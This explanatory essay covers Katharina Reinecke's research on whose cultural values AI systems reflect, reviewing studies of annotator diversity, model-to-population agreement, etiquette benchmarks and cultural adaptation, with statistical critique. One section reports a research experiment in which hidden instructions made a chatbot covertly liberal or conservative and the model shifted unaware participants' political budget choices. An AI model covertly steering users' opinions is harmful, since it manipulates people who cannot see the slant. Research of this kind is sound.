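# Katharina Reinecke on cultural pluralism and whose values AI systems reflect

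## Katharina Reinecke's position and where it comes from

Katharina Reinecke is a computer scientist at the University of Washington who studies how culture affects the way people design and use technology. Her field is human-computer interaction, the study of why people find some software easy to use and other software confusing. She argues that no technology is culturally neutral. She made this case for general readers in *Digital Culture Shock* (2025) and now applies it to artificial intelligence.

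Reinecke's position on AI consists of three claims. AI systems reflect the values of some populations more than those of others. It matters who designs these systems, who labels their data and who judges their outputs. And because no single design suits everyone, systems should suit the culture in which people use them. She has held the third claim longest, but by late 2025 she no longer thought that adapting systems to their users would solve the problem.

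### From Rwanda to LabintheWild

In 2005 the German Academic Exchange Service paid for Reinecke, then a student at the University of Koblenz, to spend six months in Rwanda. She built an e-learning application for the country's agricultural advisers, which became her diploma thesis in 2006, according to her *Curriculum Vitae* (2023). When she showed it to some of the advisers, they told her very politely that they did not like how it looked and did not find it intuitive. Reinecke told the story to UW News in September 2025 and called it an embarrassment. She had assumed that most people would prefer a plain grey and white interface to a colourful one. She had also decided whether the software should guide its users or let them explore. She made these choices without noticing that the answers depend on a person's upbringing, education, norms and values.

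She concluded that technology is never culturally neutral and went to the University of Zurich for a doctorate on the subject. Her 2010 dissertation dealt with culturally adaptive interfaces, software that changes its appearance and behaviour to suit the user's cultural background. She then took a postdoctoral position at Harvard with the computer scientist Krzysztof Gajos, and in 2015 the two published a paper on LabintheWild, the website they had built for running experiments with unpaid volunteers. Instead of payment, visitors who take a test learn how they compare with other people, for example on how individualistic they are. The site lets researchers reach people in many countries who are unlikely to visit an American laboratory. The volunteers choose to take part and need an internet connection, so they are a broader sample than American students but not a representative one.

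Reinecke joined the University of Washington in 2015. On her university homepage, she describes the Wildlab, a laboratory that looks for ways technology works worse for people unlike its makers and builds tools to correct this. She also co-founded Augury Design, a company that uses LabintheWild data to predict how well website designs will do. Her work has also turned towards AI, with a US National Science Foundation grant (2023 to 2026) to study the values of conversational AI with Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University and the psychologist Andrew Meltzoff. She now directs the Center for Globally Beneficial AI, a cross-campus initiative on personalized AI for people around the world. Her department, the Allen School, has since made a similar aim the first of its "grand challenges". White (2026) introduces that challenge in *Professors Katharina Reinecke, Noah A. Smith on transparent and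 beneficial AI* with a worry about people who do not fit the default user profile.

### Digital culture shock

Reinecke uses the term "digital culture shock" for what happens when people use technology that does not match their own cultural practices or norms. It is usually subtler than the culture shock of travellers who stay in an unfamiliar country, who often become unsettled because they cannot read the signals around them. Researchers have found that the effects on travellers include anxiety, depression and raised blood pressure, as Reinecke said in November 2025 on the podcast Breaking Math (episode *Intelligent Systems*). With digital culture shock, something seems slightly off, the software is harder to use than it should be, and users tend to blame themselves. Reinecke blames the designer for failing to anticipate how those users would see the product.

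Reinecke explains that building anything requires hundreds of small decisions, and that designers make most of them by intuition, which comes from living in a particular place. She compares this with how a self-driving car's software uses the roads in its training data to predict what will happen on a new one. Designers similarly rely on the people they have known to predict what users will want. Since nobody can design without making such choices, she concludes that neutral technology is impossible.

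One of her best examples came from Nigini Oliveira, a student from Brazil, who told her that Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer websites, was highly individualistic. Reinecke had not seen it that way. Oliveira then went through the whole interface looking for the values behind each feature. The guidelines discourage chit-chat and ask people not to thank those who answer, since they can vote the answer up instead. Contributors collect a public score. When the researchers asked Indian and Chinese participants how they would redesign the site, the participants repeatedly said they disliked being reduced to a score and would rather work as a group and get to know one another.

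Other examples are harder to interpret. Naver, a South Korean search engine, long had a larger market share there than Google. Reinecke connects its success with its bright, busy pages and with answers written by other users, whom Koreans may trust more readily than strangers. But she notes that Google often returned English-language results of little use in South Korea, which is a matter of language and content more than of taste. Publishers Weekly's review of *Digital Culture Shock* (2025) describes another case from the book, Uber's difficulties in Bangladesh. Customers there were used to negotiating fares, but the difficulties also have a non-cultural explanation, because only 11% of Bangladeshis had internet access in 2016.

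Reinecke told UW News that she had collected technology blunders like her own over the years. Such a collection can show that cultural mismatch happens and what it looks like, but not how often a design made in one place works well in another. Her broad claim therefore depends more on the argument about designers' choices than on the number of cases. That argument establishes that every product has a cultural origin, but it doesn't settle how much the origin matters to users, which can vary by product.

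The reviews of *Digital Culture Shock* do not discuss this. Publishers Weekly called the book a fascinating study, and Teach Secondary praised its tour of "knotty cultural quandaries", but both reviews are short and mostly retell the book's examples. Both present Naver as more popular than Google, whereas Reinecke said on the podcast that she believed Google had roughly caught up.

### Whose values AI systems reflect

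In AI generally, "alignment" means making a system act on human values or intentions. In Reinecke's studies, it means how closely a system's judgements agree with those of a particular group of people. Researchers measure this agreement by asking people and a model the same questions and comparing the answers. A system can be aligned in either sense without being aligned in the other. For example, a model could follow its user's instructions faithfully even if hardly anyone in Indonesia agrees with its judgements of what is rude.

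Reinecke had the second sense in mind when she told UW News that the values language models convey are aligned with only a tiny portion of the world's population. She traced this to their training data, which is mostly English text from the web. Early language models, she said, produced sentences about being proud to be an American or about growing up in a Christian home and attending church every week. Image generators drew churches when users asked for houses of worship. Self-driving cars trained in the United States would probably fail in places where tuk-tuks and donkey carts share the road.

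These examples are evidence for somewhat different things. The proud American is a persona that early models picked up from their training text, and developers could train a model to stop producing such sentences without changing its judgements. In the church example, the request didn't specify a religion, so the model defaulted to what was most common in its data. Reinecke objects that people whose temples or mosques never appear feel marginalized. The self-driving car example is a forecast, mostly about road conditions. Reinecke accepts that the cars of Waymo, the American robotaxi company, have a good safety record in the orderly American settings where it introduced them, but she doubts that they would be as safe in Cairo, or even in France or Italy. Her further point, that the wish for such a car is itself American because it presupposes a long commute alone by car, does concern values.

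Her most direct evidence about values comes from the World Values Survey, in which social scientists ask people around the world about their beliefs. She said on Breaking Math that when researchers put the survey's questions to chatbots, the answers resembled those of people in Western countries, not elsewhere. This is more exact than "a tiny portion", since people in Western countries are a minority of humanity but not a tiny one. She added that in her group's research, five minutes with a chatbot could be enough to cause reactions much like culture shock, including reduced well-being. She gave no figures for how large or common the effect was.

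### Who designs, who takes part and who labels

If design decisions come from experience, it matters whose experience designers and researchers draw on. Psychologists coined the acronym WEIRD, for Western, Educated, Industrialized, Rich and Democratic, to describe the people most of their findings were based on. Many were North American undergraduates, whom researchers studied because they were nearby and would take part for course credit or a little money. Psychologists long assumed that the results held for everyone, but when they compared populations, they found that the students' results were often at the extreme end of the range.

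Reinecke asked the same question about her own field in *How WEIRD is CHI?*, a 2021 paper with Sebastian Linxen, Christian Sturm and three other colleagues. CHI is the leading conference on human-computer interaction. On the podcast, she said some of her group's studies had found that researchers know things about only roughly 12% of the population because they almost never study the rest. She argues that designers who follow the resulting guidelines unintentionally optimize their products for WEIRD people. For decades, usability experts taught that interfaces should show as little information as possible. Google's bare search page seemed to confirm this until the company encountered users who preferred a fuller page.

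In AI, the backgrounds of annotators also matter. Annotators label examples, such as by marking a sentence as hate speech or harmless, so that developers can train a model on the labels or test it against them. People from different backgrounds often disagree about such sentences, so the label records the opinion of whoever did the work, and developers train the model as if that opinion were the correct answer. In her interviews, Reinecke talks mainly about designers and study participants. The case for more diverse annotators comes from her research with co-authors, especially *NLPositionality* (2023), a study of the perspectives built into datasets and models.

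### Cultural imperialism and homogenization

Reinecke complains that mismatches between products and their users mostly run in one direction. They would matter less if they ran in all directions. She told UW News that most of the technology people use anywhere was designed in the United States or follows interface norms developed there. Other critics had already described digital technology as a form of cultural imperialism for this reason, and she takes up this criticism in the book. She expects technology to slowly become more uniform and to work best for people who think and feel like its developers.

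Two of her examples come from Facebook. Its design lets anyone send a friend request to anyone else, which assumes a fairly flat society. In cultures where people readily accept inequalities of rank, which researchers call high "power distance", sending such a request to a superior can come close to an insult. Facebook also once decided to remove photographs of animal sacrifice, which some Muslims post at certain festivals. Reinecke allows that a Western company may be entitled to make that decision. But the company earns money from these users too, and she regards the rule as a Western and perhaps Christian standard that passes for a secular one.

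She thinks AI makes the problem more serious because people are coming to depend on it as they depend on the electricity grid, while a handful of people decide how it behaves. In her view, technology can change what people do and eventually what they value, and chatbots may do so faster because they seem so human. This goes beyond the claim that products are becoming more alike to a prediction that people will too, and her interviews offer little evidence for that prediction beyond its plausibility. In the Naver case, Google's gains in South Korea might mean that a foreign design is displacing a local one or that many Koreans came to prefer the plainer page, and market share doesn't show which.

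### What should replace one size fits all

*Digital Culture Shock* ends with ten mistaken assumptions about technology and culture. When UW News asked Reinecke which was the most consequential, she chose the belief that one size fits all. As an example, she said that Western products try to save time, often by cutting out conversation, but people in many East Asian cultures need time to build a relationship before they trust information from another person or an AI. She said companies should care because technology should be equally usable for everyone, especially given how much its makers earn, and because products that ignore local culture can fail to win customers.

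Two months after the UW News interview, the host of Breaking Math asked Reinecke whether AI systems should "code-switch", that is, change their tone, values or visual style to fit the setting. She answered "maybe". Her group's continuing research had found that some people consider it creepy when a product they associate with Silicon Valley pretends to be like them. She said she had believed for many years that the answer was to build systems that adapt, but "I actually no longer believe that's the case." She now thinks the world needs more people in more places developing technology for themselves.

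Under adaptation, the same companies serve more kinds of people but stay in charge, while local development moves the decisions elsewhere. Reinecke has come to doubt even the standard method of her own field, in which designers visit a community, study it and then build for it, because the designers bring their own values with them. She concedes that her alternative is difficult while the largest technology companies are in the United States. She has not said how communities without those companies' money and computing power would build their own AI systems.

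Globe.AI, a University of Washington group of researchers and local technology workers, is more hopeful about adaptation. Its stated vision is AI systems that can adapt to people from various cultures, including to their norms, languages and ways of communicating, without harming them or their communities. The group still considers it an open question how, and how far, AI should adapt. It defines culture as something dynamic that social groups share through learned values, norms and behaviours. Under this definition, a nation can have a culture, and so can African Americans or Latinx people within the United States. One person can belong to several such groups.

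That definition makes adaptation harder. Most of Reinecke's examples in interviews contrast countries or regions, such as Germany and South Korea, though she warns against stereotypes and stresses how much people within a country vary. A system given only a user's country would miss most of that variation. To do better, it would have to collect or infer more about the user, and a wrong inference about ethnicity or religion could offend more than a generic answer.

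Reinecke said on the podcast that she did not think every value held by some culture was worth supporting with technology, and almost immediately asked who she was to say that her own values were the right ones. She has not proposed a rule for deciding which values a system should not reflect, or said who should decide.

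## The evidence that AI systems agree more with some populations than others

*NLPositionality* (Santy, Liang et al., 2023), which Reinecke wrote with four colleagues, tests the first of her claims, that AI systems reflect the values of some populations more than those of others. Positionality, a term common in the social sciences, is the perspective a person has because of their identity, background and experience. The researchers argue that datasets and models have positionality too, because the people who build them choose the texts, the language and the annotators.

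### How NLPositionality measures agreement

The researchers took 300 items from each of two published datasets. Social Chemistry contains everyday situations with judgements of how acceptable they are, and Dynahate contains hateful and harmless statements. Volunteers on LabintheWild gave details such as their age, education and the country where they had lived longest, then gave the items new labels. By May 2023, the researchers had 16,299 annotations from 1,096 people in 87 countries. They averaged the new labels for each item within each demographic group, then correlated those averages with the dataset's original labels and with several AI models' answers for the same items. They used Pearson's r, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated.

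Among hundreds of correlations, some will be sizeable by chance. The researchers therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which makes the threshold for statistical significance stricter as the number of comparisons grows. It lowered the threshold from 0.001 to about 0.00002. This guards against seeing agreement where there is none, but it doesn't test whether a model agrees more with one group than with another.

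The team deliberately chose items likely to divide people. The situations from Social Chemistry were all labeled "controversial", and the hatred in the statements from Dynahate is mostly implicit. The groups would probably differ less on ordinary items.

One of the disputed situations was "telling a woman what to do". On a scale from −2 (very bad) to 2 (very good), women rated it −1.33 on average and men −0.38, so the women's label was "it's bad" and the men's "it's okay". Non-binary volunteers averaged −0.33, which also rounds to "okay", but their ratings varied widely. Three ratings, one each of "very bad", "bad" and "very good", would produce exactly the published average and variance, and in that case nobody in the group would have chosen "okay".

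### What the correlations show

Santy and colleagues compared the volunteers' ratings of social acceptability with Social Chemistry's labels and with the ratings of GPT-4 and Delphi, a model built to make moral judgements. They grouped countries by the cultural regions of the World Values Survey, in which "Confucian" covers China, Japan, South Korea and their neighbours.

| Where volunteers had lived longest | Ratings | Social Chemistry | Delphi | GPT-4 |
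|---|---|---|---|---|
| English-speaking | 8,289 | 0.76 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Confucian | 528 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Baltic | 140 | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Protestant Europe | 706 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| Catholic Europe | 452 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.68 |
| West and South Asia | 413 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Orthodox Europe | 426 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| African-Islamic | 316 | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Latin America | 281 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.47 |

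The researchers conclude that datasets and models align mostly with Western, White, college-educated and younger people. The table supports part of this. English-speaking countries rank first or tie for first in two of the three columns, and Latin America and the African-Islamic countries rank last in all three. But East Asians agree with GPT-4 as much as English speakers do, and more than Protestant Europeans, so "Western" is a poor name for the pattern. It is also puzzling that GPT-4 correlated about equally with Christians (0.73) and Muslims (0.72), given its weaker agreement with people from African-Islamic countries.

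On hate speech, Dynahate's labels correlated at 0.70 with the ratings of people from English-speaking countries and at 0.40 or less with those of people from most other regions. The models agreed at most moderately with any group. GPT-4 reached 0.41 with English speakers, and Perspective API, a widely used toxicity detector, 0.33. Among ethnic groups, Perspective agreed least with White Americans. GPT-4's low scores may partly reflect differences in the instructions. Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, point out that the volunteers judged whether a text was hate speech, while the models were also told to consider rude or unreasonable language.

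### How much of the gap is noise

English speakers gave about 28 ratings for every Social Chemistry item. Latin Americans gave 281 ratings in all, and the published significance values imply that these covered only about 55 of the 300 items, with roughly five ratings each. An average based on five ratings is less reliable than one based on 28, which weakens its correlation with any other measure.

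A rough calculation, which is an illustration and not part of the study, shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a single rating has a reliability of 0.4, where 1 would mean no noise at all. The Spearman-Brown formula then gives the reliability of an average of k ratings:

reliability = 0.4k / (1 + 0.4(k − 1))

The reliability is 0.95 for 28 ratings and 0.77 for five. Noise multiplies a correlation by the square root of the reliability. If both groups' true correlation with the dataset were 0.78, the researchers would have measured about 0.76 for English speakers and 0.68 for Latin Americans. They measured 0.45 for Latin Americans, so this kind of noise explains only about a quarter of the gap between the groups.

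A group with few ratings does not always get a low score. The Baltic group had only 140 ratings, covering about 41 items three or four times each, yet it scored 0.73. With so few ratings, noise alone should have lowered a true score of 0.78 to about 0.65.

The formula doesn't account for a second problem. With only 55 items, the 95% confidence interval for the Latin American figure runs from about 0.2 to 0.64. Each volunteer rated up to 25 situations, so the 281 ratings could have come from as few as a dozen people, in a group that also included the Philippines. Latin Americans probably agree less with the dataset, but the size of the difference is very uncertain.

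Comparing native speakers of English with everyone else is safer, because the non-native speakers gave 2,157 ratings. The Social Chemistry dataset had a correlation of 0.76 with native speakers' ratings and 0.62 with non-native speakers' ratings, while GPT-4 had correlations of 0.71 and 0.64. Under the same assumptions, noise accounts for about a quarter of the gap for Social Chemistry and half of the gap for GPT-4. The evidence of a skew is therefore stronger for Social Chemistry than for GPT-4.

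Santy and colleagues acknowledge several of these weaknesses. They write that small groups may not represent their populations, that averages can hide individual variation, and that demographic categories are a crude stand-in for what people believe. They also studied only two tasks, both of which ask for a label, whereas most people now use AI to produce text. The items were in English, so volunteers from Japan or Brazil had to read it well, which may have made them more like Americans than their compatriots are. If so, the study understates the real differences.

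### What newer models do

The models tested in *NLPositionality* are now outdated, and later evidence is mixed. Brown and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Flash label four datasets, including the hate-speech items from *NLPositionality*, and checked how often each model matched each annotator. On those items, the models agreed slightly less with White, male and college-educated annotators, the reverse of what the 2023 results would suggest. On two other datasets, they mostly agreed more with White annotators. The gaps were about 5% at most, and how much annotators disagreed about a text predicted the models' agreement far better than the annotators' demographics did. Brown and colleagues conclude that under-representation of particular groups is not a substantial concern when researchers use models as annotators.

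Alipour, Sen and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, tested whether the difference between two groups' correlations is itself significant, which *NLPositionality* did not do. The only difference that held across all five datasets, with about 220,000 annotations in total, was that the models agreed less with Black annotators than with White ones. On the *NLPositionality* items, GPT-4o mini's correlation was 0.66 with White annotators and 0.41 with Black annotators. Even so, gender and ethnicity explained very little of whether a model matched an individual annotator. A statistical model with only those two traits had a pseudo-R², a rough measure of how much variation it explains, of 0.015. This rose to 0.213 when the researchers added how hard the text was to judge, how easily the annotator took offence and how much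 the annotator's group agreed internally.

The two teams used the same hate-speech data but reached opposite results about White annotators. One likely reason is that they grouped the annotators differently. LabintheWild asked only people in the United States about their ethnicity. White people make up 62% of the annotators in Alipour and colleagues' version of the data but only 28% in Brown and colleagues' version, which suggests that Brown and colleagues put many people from other countries in the "non-white" group. Neither team compared countries, so their results concern divisions within societies, mainly American society, and don't test Reinecke's claim about the rest of the world.

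Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, did compare countries, with a far better sample. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, representative of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The participants saw ordinary chatbot requests and chose the answer they preferred. Models wrote the answers, and the researchers selected some that expressed opposite values on the two dimensions along which societies differ most in the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious to secular values, the other from a concern with survival and security to self-expression. For example, a chatbot could offer someone struggling with a loss the support of their faith, or say that healing takes time. The team then gave the same requests to 21 models and had another model classify the answers.

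People in every country varied widely on both dimensions, with most near the middle. The models' English answers fell almost entirely in the secular, self-expressive corner and matched only 41% of the participants' preference scores. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models' answers in Hindi moved towards traditional and survival values. These results are the best evidence for the skew. Many Americans fell outside the secular, self-expressive corner, so a model's answers can differ from the values of much of the population in the country that produced it.

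Better language skills do not always bring a model closer to local values. Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025), in *Multilingual != Multicultural*, asked models in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese to imagine surveying people on a topic, and compared the answers with real surveys. Among Google's Gemma models, those with better language skills also fitted local values better, but OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o showed no such improvement outside English. Survey-based tests have problems, and in this study the models' answers were less stable than human ones.

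Two papers from 2026 tested more recent models. One of them, *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 matched the majority of human annotators on 88 to 89% of moral judgements, about as often as the annotators agreed with each other. But the models gave different moral grounds for their verdicts. A test like *NLPositionality*, which looks only at verdicts, would not detect this.

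In *Lessons Without Borders?* (2026), people and models read stories and stated the moral in several languages. The morals from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 were closer to the average person's moral than people's morals were to each other. They also varied less between languages and favoured widely shared values, such as security and benevolence, over contested ones, such as power. When readers chose between morals written by people, they preferred those from their own culture, but they liked the models' morals even more. Market success would therefore be a poor sign that a model represents its users' cultures, and for some purposes users may not mind that it doesn't.

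### Whether more diverse annotators would help

Santy and colleagues noticed that both datasets agreed best with people like their original annotators. Social Chemistry's annotators were largely White, college-educated American women, and Dynahate's were mostly young, White British women. But although most of Social Chemistry's annotators were in their thirties, the dataset agreed better with volunteers in their twenties (0.74) than in their thirties (0.66). Two datasets are also too few to separate the annotators' influence from that of the researchers who chose the items and wrote the instructions.

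The team recommends that researchers record every design choice, state their own perspective, recruit annotators from diverse backgrounds and document who those annotators were. It also asks researchers to publish individual labels and to train models in ways that keep disagreement visible, rather than averaging the labels or taking a majority vote. The team wants some datasets and models made specifically for neglected languages and communities, because technology can be inclusive without every product working for everyone.

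In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues tested whether a model's behavior depends on whose ratings it is trained on. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a chatbot's answers on gender-related topics, then trained seven small models on the ratings of different groups. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's, by 3.5 percentage points. Models scored almost 5 points higher on emotional awareness when trained on liberals' ratings rather than conservatives', or on White people's rather than Black people's. The choice of raters therefore affected the models' behavior, though the effects were small.

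How the researchers handled disagreement mattered more. Relative to the untrained models, toxicity scores fell by 0.242 when they kept every rating, by 0.158 when they used the majority's verdict, and by only 0.039 when they kept just the answers on which all raters agreed. These results support the advice against majority votes but not the advice against averaging, which lowered scores by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping every rating. The experiment is also flawed as a test of pluralism because GPT-4o mini scored the trained models, so the improvements are measured by one model's standards. Less toxic output is a worthwhile goal, but it is not the same as output that more kinds of people would endorse.

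Another obstacle is a lack of variety in the answers people rate. Developers usually have people choose between several answers from existing models, and if those answers are all alike, even a diverse group of raters cannot express its differences. Zhang and colleagues found that in 60 to 80% of cases, four answers from the same model included none that expressed traditional values, or none that expressed survival values. Drawing the answers from 21 different models did not fix the problem, but asking one model to write four answers "that represent diverse values" raised the share of sets with at least one traditional answer from 15% to 60%.

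The team then trained models to favour each kind of value. Training on the usual answers barely changed them. After training on the varied answers, the models expressed the intended value more strongly than the originals in about 70 to 90% of comparisons. A judge model replaced the human raters here, so the experiment shows only that models can learn such preferences when the data contain them. The result still adds an important point to Reinecke's argument about who labels the data, because recruiting more diverse annotators would achieve little unless they also had more diverse answers to judge.

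### How biased models influence their users

A skew matters more if it influences people's views. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), by Fisher, Feng and colleagues, with Reinecke as last author, reports an experiment on this. The researchers recruited 299 Americans, half Democrats and half Republicans, each of whom chatted with a version of GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the model liberal for some participants and conservative for others, and a third group used a neutral version. None of the participants knew that the model might be biased.

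In one task, participants played a mayor dividing money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. They proposed a budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education by 5.7 percentage points on average and gave veterans 5.5 points more. Republicans who talked to the liberal model took 6.6 points from public safety and gave education 5 more. In the other task, participants used the model to learn about obscure political topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to dissolve than ordinary marriage. Many again moved towards the model's position, even when it clashed with their party's. About 54% of those with a biased model recognized the bias, but the researchers found no sign that recognizing it reduced the model's influence on them.

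These models were far more partisan than anything a company would normally release, and Fisher and colleagues measured opinions only immediately after a conversation that averaged five exchanges. They studied party politics in one country, so their results do not show that a chatbot's cultural leanings change what people elsewhere value, which is what Reinecke fears. Their closest evidence is that the neutral model also moved Democrats and Republicans in a liberal direction on topics that liberals usually support, without being instructed to. The experiment had no group that read about the topics elsewhere, so it can't show whether the model's slant or simply the information moved them.

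## The proposal that AI systems adapt to culture

Reinecke first tested her third claim, that systems should suit the culture in which people use them, on software interfaces. In *Improving Performance, Perceived Usability, and Aesthetics with Culturally Adaptive User Interfaces* (2011), she and Abraham Bernstein evaluated MOCCA, a to-do list in which users entered where they lived, where else they had lived and for how long. MOCCA averaged those countries' scores for traits such as individualism and acceptance of hierarchy, then set its colours, menus and amount of guidance to match. Forty-one people of 25 nationalities worked 22% faster with their personal version than with the American one and made 69% fewer errors, and 66% preferred it. *Knowing What a User Likes* (2013), also by Reinecke and Bernstein, compared MOCCA's predictions with the choices of 105 people, most of them from Rwanda,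 Switzerland and Thailand. The predictions matched 51% of preferences, or 61% after a simple learning step, compared with 33% for random designs. The gain in speed doesn't prove that culture was responsible, because the American version was an extreme design. The United States had the highest individualism score of any country, so the rules gave its version very few colours. A single, more colourful design for everybody might have done as well.

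### Judging manners in 75 countries

To adapt to culture, an AI system has to change its judgements as well as its appearance. *NORMAD* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2024), which Reinecke co-wrote with four others, calls this cultural adaptability and distinguishes it from cultural knowledge. A model may have learned that many Indians consider it rude to eat with the left hand, yet fail to apply this to a story in which a character does so.

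The researchers used GPT-4 to turn rules of etiquette from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational resource that draws on interviews with communities, into 2,633 short stories covering 75 countries. The stories never name a country. A model must classify the behaviour in each story as acceptable, unacceptable or neither, and is given one of three kinds of context. The most explicit is the rule itself, and the others are a general value plus the country, or the country alone. In Sarah's story, the rule is "avoid eating with your left hand", the value is "hygiene in dining" and the country is India.

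When shown the rule, two graduate students judged 95.6% of a sample of stories correctly. Mistral-7b, a small open model, reached 81.8%, which Rao and colleagues reported as the best result. GPT-4 scored 87.6%, but it had written the stories, which may have given it an unfair advantage. When given only the country, the best models judged little more than half of the stories correctly. Larger models did better overall, but they did best on stories from English-speaking countries and worse on those from African-Islamic ones. They also had trouble with stories about gifts, where the rules can cover number, colour and presentation.

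In November 2026, Singh, Pathak and colleagues repeated the test on seven models, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, with a corrected set of 2,615 stories (*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*).

| Help given with the story | People | Best models in 2024 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | 95.6% | 81.8% (GPT-4: 87.6%) | 92.8% |
| A value and the country | 91.6% | 59–63% | 71.5% |
| The country alone | not tested | 51–56% | 65.3% |

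Gemini now scores nearly as well as people when it is given the rule, but its score drops 27.5 points when it is given only the country. Nearly 26 of those points come from the "neither" stories, which are labeled neutral in the benchmark. Singh and colleagues show that these stories are flawed.

Rao and colleagues made each neutral story by pairing a story with an irrelevant rule from another part of the world. In one, a guest greets a host and thanks her before leaving, while the rule is about dressing neatly and avoiding old clothes. Anyone who sees both can tell that the rule doesn't apply and answer "neither". But someone who sees only the story and the word "Peru" can't know there was an irrelevant rule, and might reasonably answer that thanking a host is acceptable, which the benchmark counts as wrong. When given only the country with each story, Gemini got none of the 797 neutral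 stories right, but about 94% of the others.

The score therefore combines whether a norm applies with whether somebody followed it. Singh and colleagues scored the two separately using Youden's J, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers. When they replaced the rule with the country's name, the models' average fell from 0.63 to 0.05 on whether the norm applied, but only from 0.88 to 0.53 on whether the person had followed it. Explaining what "neither" meant helped the models a good deal when they were given the rule, but much less when they weren't.

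Part of the drop still reflects missing knowledge or a failure to use it. GPT-5.6 Luna, the other leading model in the audit, recognized 96% of violations when given the rule and 62% when given only the country. On 22 stories about unsuitable gifts in Latin America, one model wrongly approved a single gift and another approved all 22.

The human score of 91.6% isn't directly comparable with the models' scores. It comes from students from India, China and South Korea who judged 36 stories in all and needed to know only their own country's customs, while the models needed to know those of 75 countries. Still, given a value and a country, the students recognized about 92% of the neutral stories, while Gemini recognized 15%. The students saw only a dozen such stories, from the older version of the data, but a hint about the norm may be enough for people to notice that the norm is irrelevant.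 An assistant without that ability would bring up national customs where they are irrelevant.

Knowing a country's manners is therefore no longer the main obstacle for the strongest models. But Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the Cultural Atlas records only the dominant customs of each country, so a model could answer every question correctly and still misjudge what a particular Indian family thinks about using the left hand.

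### Learning values from behaviour

NormAd depends on written norms. In *Culturally-attuned AI*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025) instead tried to have a program infer values from what people do, much as children learn from those around them. Nigini Oliveira is the former student who had pointed out Stack Exchange's individualism to Reinecke. Reinecke helped to conceive the study, analyse the data and write the paper. The senior author was Rajesh Rao, a computer scientist at the University of Washington.

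The team recruited 190 White and 110 Latino adults in the United States. Earlier research had described Latinos as more collectivist, so the team expected them to share more. Participants played a simplified version of the video game Overcooked, in which they had 60 seconds to cook as many onion soups as possible. In the other half of the kitchen, a second chef had to walk further to fetch onions. Participants could leave an onion on a shared counter for this chef, but doing so left them less time to score points. The second chef, which participants didn't know was a bot, called for help whenever it passed the counter empty-handed.

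In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup they delivered, and White participants 0.14. The standard deviations, 0.28 and 0.21, were larger than the averages, so people within each group differed a great deal. Dividing the gap by the pooled standard deviation gives the effect size:

pooled standard deviation = √((109 × 0.28² + 189 × 0.21²) / 298) ≈ 0.24

effect size = (0.24 − 0.14) / 0.24 ≈ 0.42

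If sharing followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen Latino participant would have shared more than a randomly chosen White participant about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The real data are skewed, so this figure is rough, but the two groups clearly overlap heavily.

It is also uncertain whether ethnicity explains the gap. Women made up 78% of the White group and 52% of the Latino group, and the researchers report that gender also influenced how people played. The gap was short-lived as well. In the second round, participants moved to the harder side of the kitchen, where a bot helped half of them and ignored the rest. Those who had received help shared significantly more in the third round, and by then the difference between Latino and White participants was no longer significant. If brief help can change sharing this much, sharing may be a weak guide to people's lasting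 values.

### How inverse reinforcement learning works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, engineers choose the rewards and a program learns behaviour that earns them. In inverse reinforcement learning, the program observes behaviour and infers the rewards behind it. In the University of Washington's tennis example, an ordinary program would be rewarded for scoring points, while an inverse one would watch professionals and work out that they wanted to score points.

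Oliveira and colleagues described each moment of the game with 18 numbers, such as where the chef stood, whether there was an onion on the counter and whether the other chef was holding one. A small neural network turned these numbers into a reward. The program began with arbitrary rewards, worked out the best way to play under them and compared its play with that of the participants. It then corrected the reward for each situation in proportion to the mismatch:

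correction = how often people reached the situation − how often the program did

The program repeated this many times, raising the value of situations people sought out and lowering the value of those they avoided. The data were 2,958 short sequences, each beginning when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player put it in the pot or on the counter. Only 476 ended with the player sharing the onion.

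The researchers trained one agent on each group's play. On a scale where onions in the agent's own pot were worth 1, an onion in the other chef's hands was worth 0.08 to the "White" agent and 0.27 to the "Latino" agent. In six kitchens with different layouts, the Latino agent's rewards still favoured sharing more strongly than the White agent's, without further training.

The team then transferred these weights to a different problem. At each step, an agent with some money could keep it or give one unit to a poorer agent. Both had unpredictable expenses, and the richer agent was penalized if its balance fell to zero. The agent with the Latino weights donated more often.

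This is weaker evidence of generalization than it sounds. The researchers matched "other agent has onion" to "other agent has the resource" by hand, and an agent that earns more reward when somebody else has money will tend to give more away. They had no people play the donation game, so nobody knows whether Latino participants would have given more than White ones. Oliveira and colleagues say that if people's choices didn't match the agents', the agents would be culturally misaligned. They mention an experiment in which Maasai men in East Africa played a trust game differently when it was described in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. People's generosity with onions may similarly be a poor predictor of their generosity with money.

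The weights also make the groups look further apart than their behaviour does. One weight is more than three times the other, while one group shared 1.7 times as much as the other on average. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but a designer who saw only the weights could easily mistake a modest difference in averages for a sharp difference in values. Each agent also learned from its group as a whole, so it would misrepresent the many Latino participants who shared little and the White participants who shared a lot.

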